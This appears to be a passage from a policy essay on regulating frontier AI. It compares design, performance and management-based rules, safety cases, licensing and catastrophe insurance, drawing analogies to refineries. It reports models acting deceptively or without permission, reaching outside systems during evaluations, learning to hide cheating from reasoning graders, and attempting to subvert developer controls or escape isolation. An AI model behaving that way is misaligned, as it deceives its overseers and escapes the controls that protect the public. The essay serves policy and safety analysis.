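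Outside assessors could partly avoid the problem by examining how the developer trained the model. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its developer's controls. The claims are that training didn't reward subversion, strong tests found no tendency towards it, the model never attempted it while employees were using the model, and monitoring would detect any reasoning behind it. Checking them requires training records and internal logs as well as the finished model.

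In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations, including Apollo and METR, some of this access. Apollo's team of six will work inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but complained that they fell short of an earlier promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. A regulator relying on such assessments would need a law making access compulsory, because a company can end a voluntary arrangement if it dislikes the findings.

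### Correcting failures in time

Developers can correct some failures before they reach the public. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's head of safety systems explained that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to act without asking permission. These faults occurred often enough for ordinary testing to find them.

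The failures of test environments in 2026 were harder to catch. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got access to real organisations during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI responded within weeks by pausing some training and strengthening its controls. The industry therefore got a serious warning without a catastrophe, which people living near a refinery may never get. But outsiders bore the harm, and each developer decided how much to change.

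Correction also has to be fast. In August, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something concerning. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were then expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A real breach could therefore continue for about an hour even if everyone followed the procedure. Guidelines OpenAI published in September recommend a system that can pause a run automatically, which would be a clear improvement if false alarms don't lead staff to switch it off.

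A clean record is even weaker evidence of safety for AI than for refineries. A refinery may use the same acid unit for decades, so its past is at least some guide to its future. AI companies replace their models within months, and the new model may be able to do harm that the old one could not. If a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), nobody can recall all the copies. For severe harms, a regulator would therefore often have to act before release, and sometimes before training.

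### Whether AI has a safer process to require

Because measurement and correction are both in doubt, a proven safer method would be worth requiring if one existed. As with refineries, the decision would depend on how much experience companies have with the method, whether it removes the danger or only moves it, and how much conversion would cost.

The most developed candidate in AI is isolation, which means training and testing models where they can't reach outside systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that developers should train frontier models without live internet access. It describes several layers of isolation, from limits on what the model may do to barriers that cut the whole group of computers off from the internet. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continually try to get out. But isolation this strict has been in use for only a few months, and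 OpenAI does the testing itself.

Isolating a model contains the danger without removing it, like a wall around the waterworks' chlorine tank. The model keeps its dangerous abilities, and customers will eventually connect it to the internet. OpenAI warns against relying on isolation alone. As the model gains wider access, the company plans to depend more on the model's good behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system.

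OpenAI reported that conversion brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no figure. In August, many of its runs were still waiting to move to the new systems. A company designing a new data centre could probably include isolation from the start for much less, as with new refineries.

Another candidate is hiding a model's written reasoning from the automated graders that score its work during reinforcement learning. OpenAI recommends this, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. If a grader marks down reasoning that mentions cheating, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it. OpenAI researchers saw this happen in a 2025 experiment, reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*.

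This precaution is probably inexpensive, and an inspector could verify it by checking what information the grader receives. But it only keeps a warning signal working, like preventing tampering with a gas detector. A grader that can't see the reasoning may also miss some cheating and reward it. Pachocki also found that reinforcement learning and model-written training text can make reasoning easier for a model to control, so the precaution may only delay the loss of the signal.

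Two more ambitious ideas are closer to inherently safer processes, but they are still proposals. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes building systems with a mathematical guarantee of safety. Engineers would need a model of the world, a precise definition of what counts as safe, and a way to verify that the system meets that definition. This is realistic for a small controller at a waterworks, where the guarantee might be that two valves are never open together. For a general-purpose AI system, the guarantee would be only as good as the description of everything the system might affect.

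In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. This might remove one source of danger, but a user could bring some of it back by connecting the system to software that acts on its answers. Nobody appears to have shown that either proposal works for a frontier model.

AI therefore has no equivalent of sulfuric acid alkylation, which refineries have used for decades. This weakens the argument for requiring a particular technology, though the usual argument for a performance standard is also weak. Regulators can require isolation and protected reasoning as minimum precautions, but neither would justify less scrutiny of everything else.

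### One rule on isolated testing, written three ways

Suppose a regulator wants to prevent models from reaching outside systems during tests. It could write a design standard, a performance standard or a management-based rule. All three are hypothetical.

| Type of rule | What it commands | How a developer could evade it | How the regulator could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design standard | The developer shall run every test in which a model can execute code on computers with no live internet connection. | Call the work something other than a test. | Inspect the computers without notice and compare their activity with the developer's list of tests. |
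| Performance standard | An independent team, using the developer's strongest model, shall fail to reach any outside system in 20 trials. | Prepare one well-protected environment for the trials, or supply a weaker model. | Let the team choose the date, the environment and the model. |
| Management-based rule | The developer shall list the ways in which a model could get out, write a plan to prevent each, follow it, and revise it for every new model. | Write a plan too vague to break. | Have outside experts judge the plan and compare it with records that nobody can alter. |

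The design standard is the easiest to enforce if it defines "test" broadly enough to include training and research. But it would also cover a lot of harmless work. A student's small model doesn't need the precautions that OpenAI applies to Astra, so the rule should apply only to models above some level of computing power or ability. The bigger weakness is that an inspector could confirm there is no direct internet connection and still miss a route through another of the company's systems.

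The performance standard would catch that weakness if the team found the route. It would also let a developer keep a limited connection, if it could make one safe. But 20 trials without an escape are weak evidence of safety, because an environment from which the model would escape in 14 percent of trials has about a 5 percent chance of passing all 20. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the escape rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 independent trials without an escape. A more capable model might also succeed where its predecessor failed, so the team would have to repeat the trials for each new model.

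The management-based rule covers routes that neither the regulator nor the testing team has thought of, because the developer has to look for them. A useful addition from OpenAI's guidelines is to store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can later change. Outside experts could then check whether staff had followed the plan. They would still have to judge the plan itself, which is the usual difficulty with such rules.

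The design standard seems the best starting point for isolation, because the basic precaution is simple and an inspector can check much of it without predicting how a model will behave. An equivalency clause, like the one in section 111(h) of the Clean Air Act, could let a developer use another method once that method had passed the trials in the table. A regulator whose statute barred it from prescribing methods, as section 550 did for chemical security, would have to use one of the other two forms.

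### Principles first, or rules now

Many writers on AI policy would hesitate to write even this much into law. Ritchie and colleagues recount that the UK government argued in 2022 for regulating the use of AI rather than the technology itself, and that it preferred guidance and voluntary measures to new duties. In *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025), Cary Coglianese and Colton Crum argue that AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed limits. They favour management-based rules, which let a company choose its own methods under human oversight.

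Schuett and colleagues take a middle position, arguing that governments should start with broad principles, such as a duty to keep frontier models safe and secure. Governments should also closely oversee how developers apply these principles and urgently hire experts. They should then make the rules more specific as everyone learns more. Ritchie and colleagues likewise recommend a flexible, principles-based regulator for Britain.

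Schuett and colleagues make their proposal easier to test by stating its assumptions. They assume, for instance, that many safety practices are at an early stage and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They accept that more rules might be better if these assumptions are wrong. The evidence on written reasoning has shifted, which supports their caution about that method. Isolation has since become easier to specify, and they already accept that governments could write some requirements as rules from the start.

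The proposal also depends on close oversight by experts, and a government can pass a principle much faster than it can hire them. Without enough experts, the principle becomes a general duty that each developer interprets for itself. Developers might fill the gap themselves. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a body to set safety standards by early 2027, according to thezvi. Such a body could update its standards faster than an agency could, but its founders would be writing standards for their own products.

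### Safety cases and licences

Advocates of safety cases would put the burden of proof on the developer. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release. The developer could choose any method, but it would have to show how its evidence supports a conclusion that critics could challenge. A developer testing a model in isolation, for example, might claim that the model can't escape, and support the claim by describing the barriers, reporting the results of trials and explaining why a stronger model would also fail.

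This approach has gained support from inside the industry. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also finds significant limitations in existing work on AI safety cases, compared with established practice in other industries. A good safety case would at least show a regulator where evidence is missing.

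Belfield would add a licence. At first, developers would notify the government before a frontier training run. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, possibly a safety case. Eventually the regulator could refuse permission to train or release a model. Governments could enforce this by controlling who may accumulate the large numbers of advanced chips needed for such training.

A licence deals with irreversible harm better than a recall does. It also gives the regulator a penalty it might actually use, because delaying a model that has no customers yet is much less disruptive than withdrawing one in use. But the regulator would still have to decide whether the evidence was good enough, often before the model existed. Belfield would choose which training runs to scrutinise by how much computing they use, which is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger. He accepts that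 his proposals would make much less sense if better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with far less computing.

### Making insurers care

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, proposes requiring frontier developers to insure against catastrophic accidents. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a reason to inspect its customers, fund safety research and charge careful companies less.

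Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $500 billion disaster. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but the developer can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is $50 million. A safeguard that costs $100 million a year and removes 90 percent of the risk would prevent $450 million in expected harm a year but save the developer only $45 million, so the developer has no financial reason to buy it.

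If the law required $300 billion of insurance, a fair premium would be about $300 million a year, or $30 million with the safeguard. Spending $100 million on the safeguard would save the developer $270 million in premiums. This works only if the insurer estimates the risk correctly. If it mistakenly put the original risk at 1 in 10,000, the safeguard would reduce the premium by only $27 million, and the developer would again do without it.

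Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else will pay for the damage. Trout therefore wants to require insurance only for catastrophic risks. The requirement would encourage developers to form a specialised insurer or one they own jointly, and would forbid a developer to insure itself through a subsidiary. He acknowledges that insurers sometimes underprice risks to win customers. A single insurer covering all the major developers would be under less pressure to do that, and it could compare their methods. But it would have no more past catastrophes to learn from than a regulator, so it too would need compulsory access to the developers' models and records.
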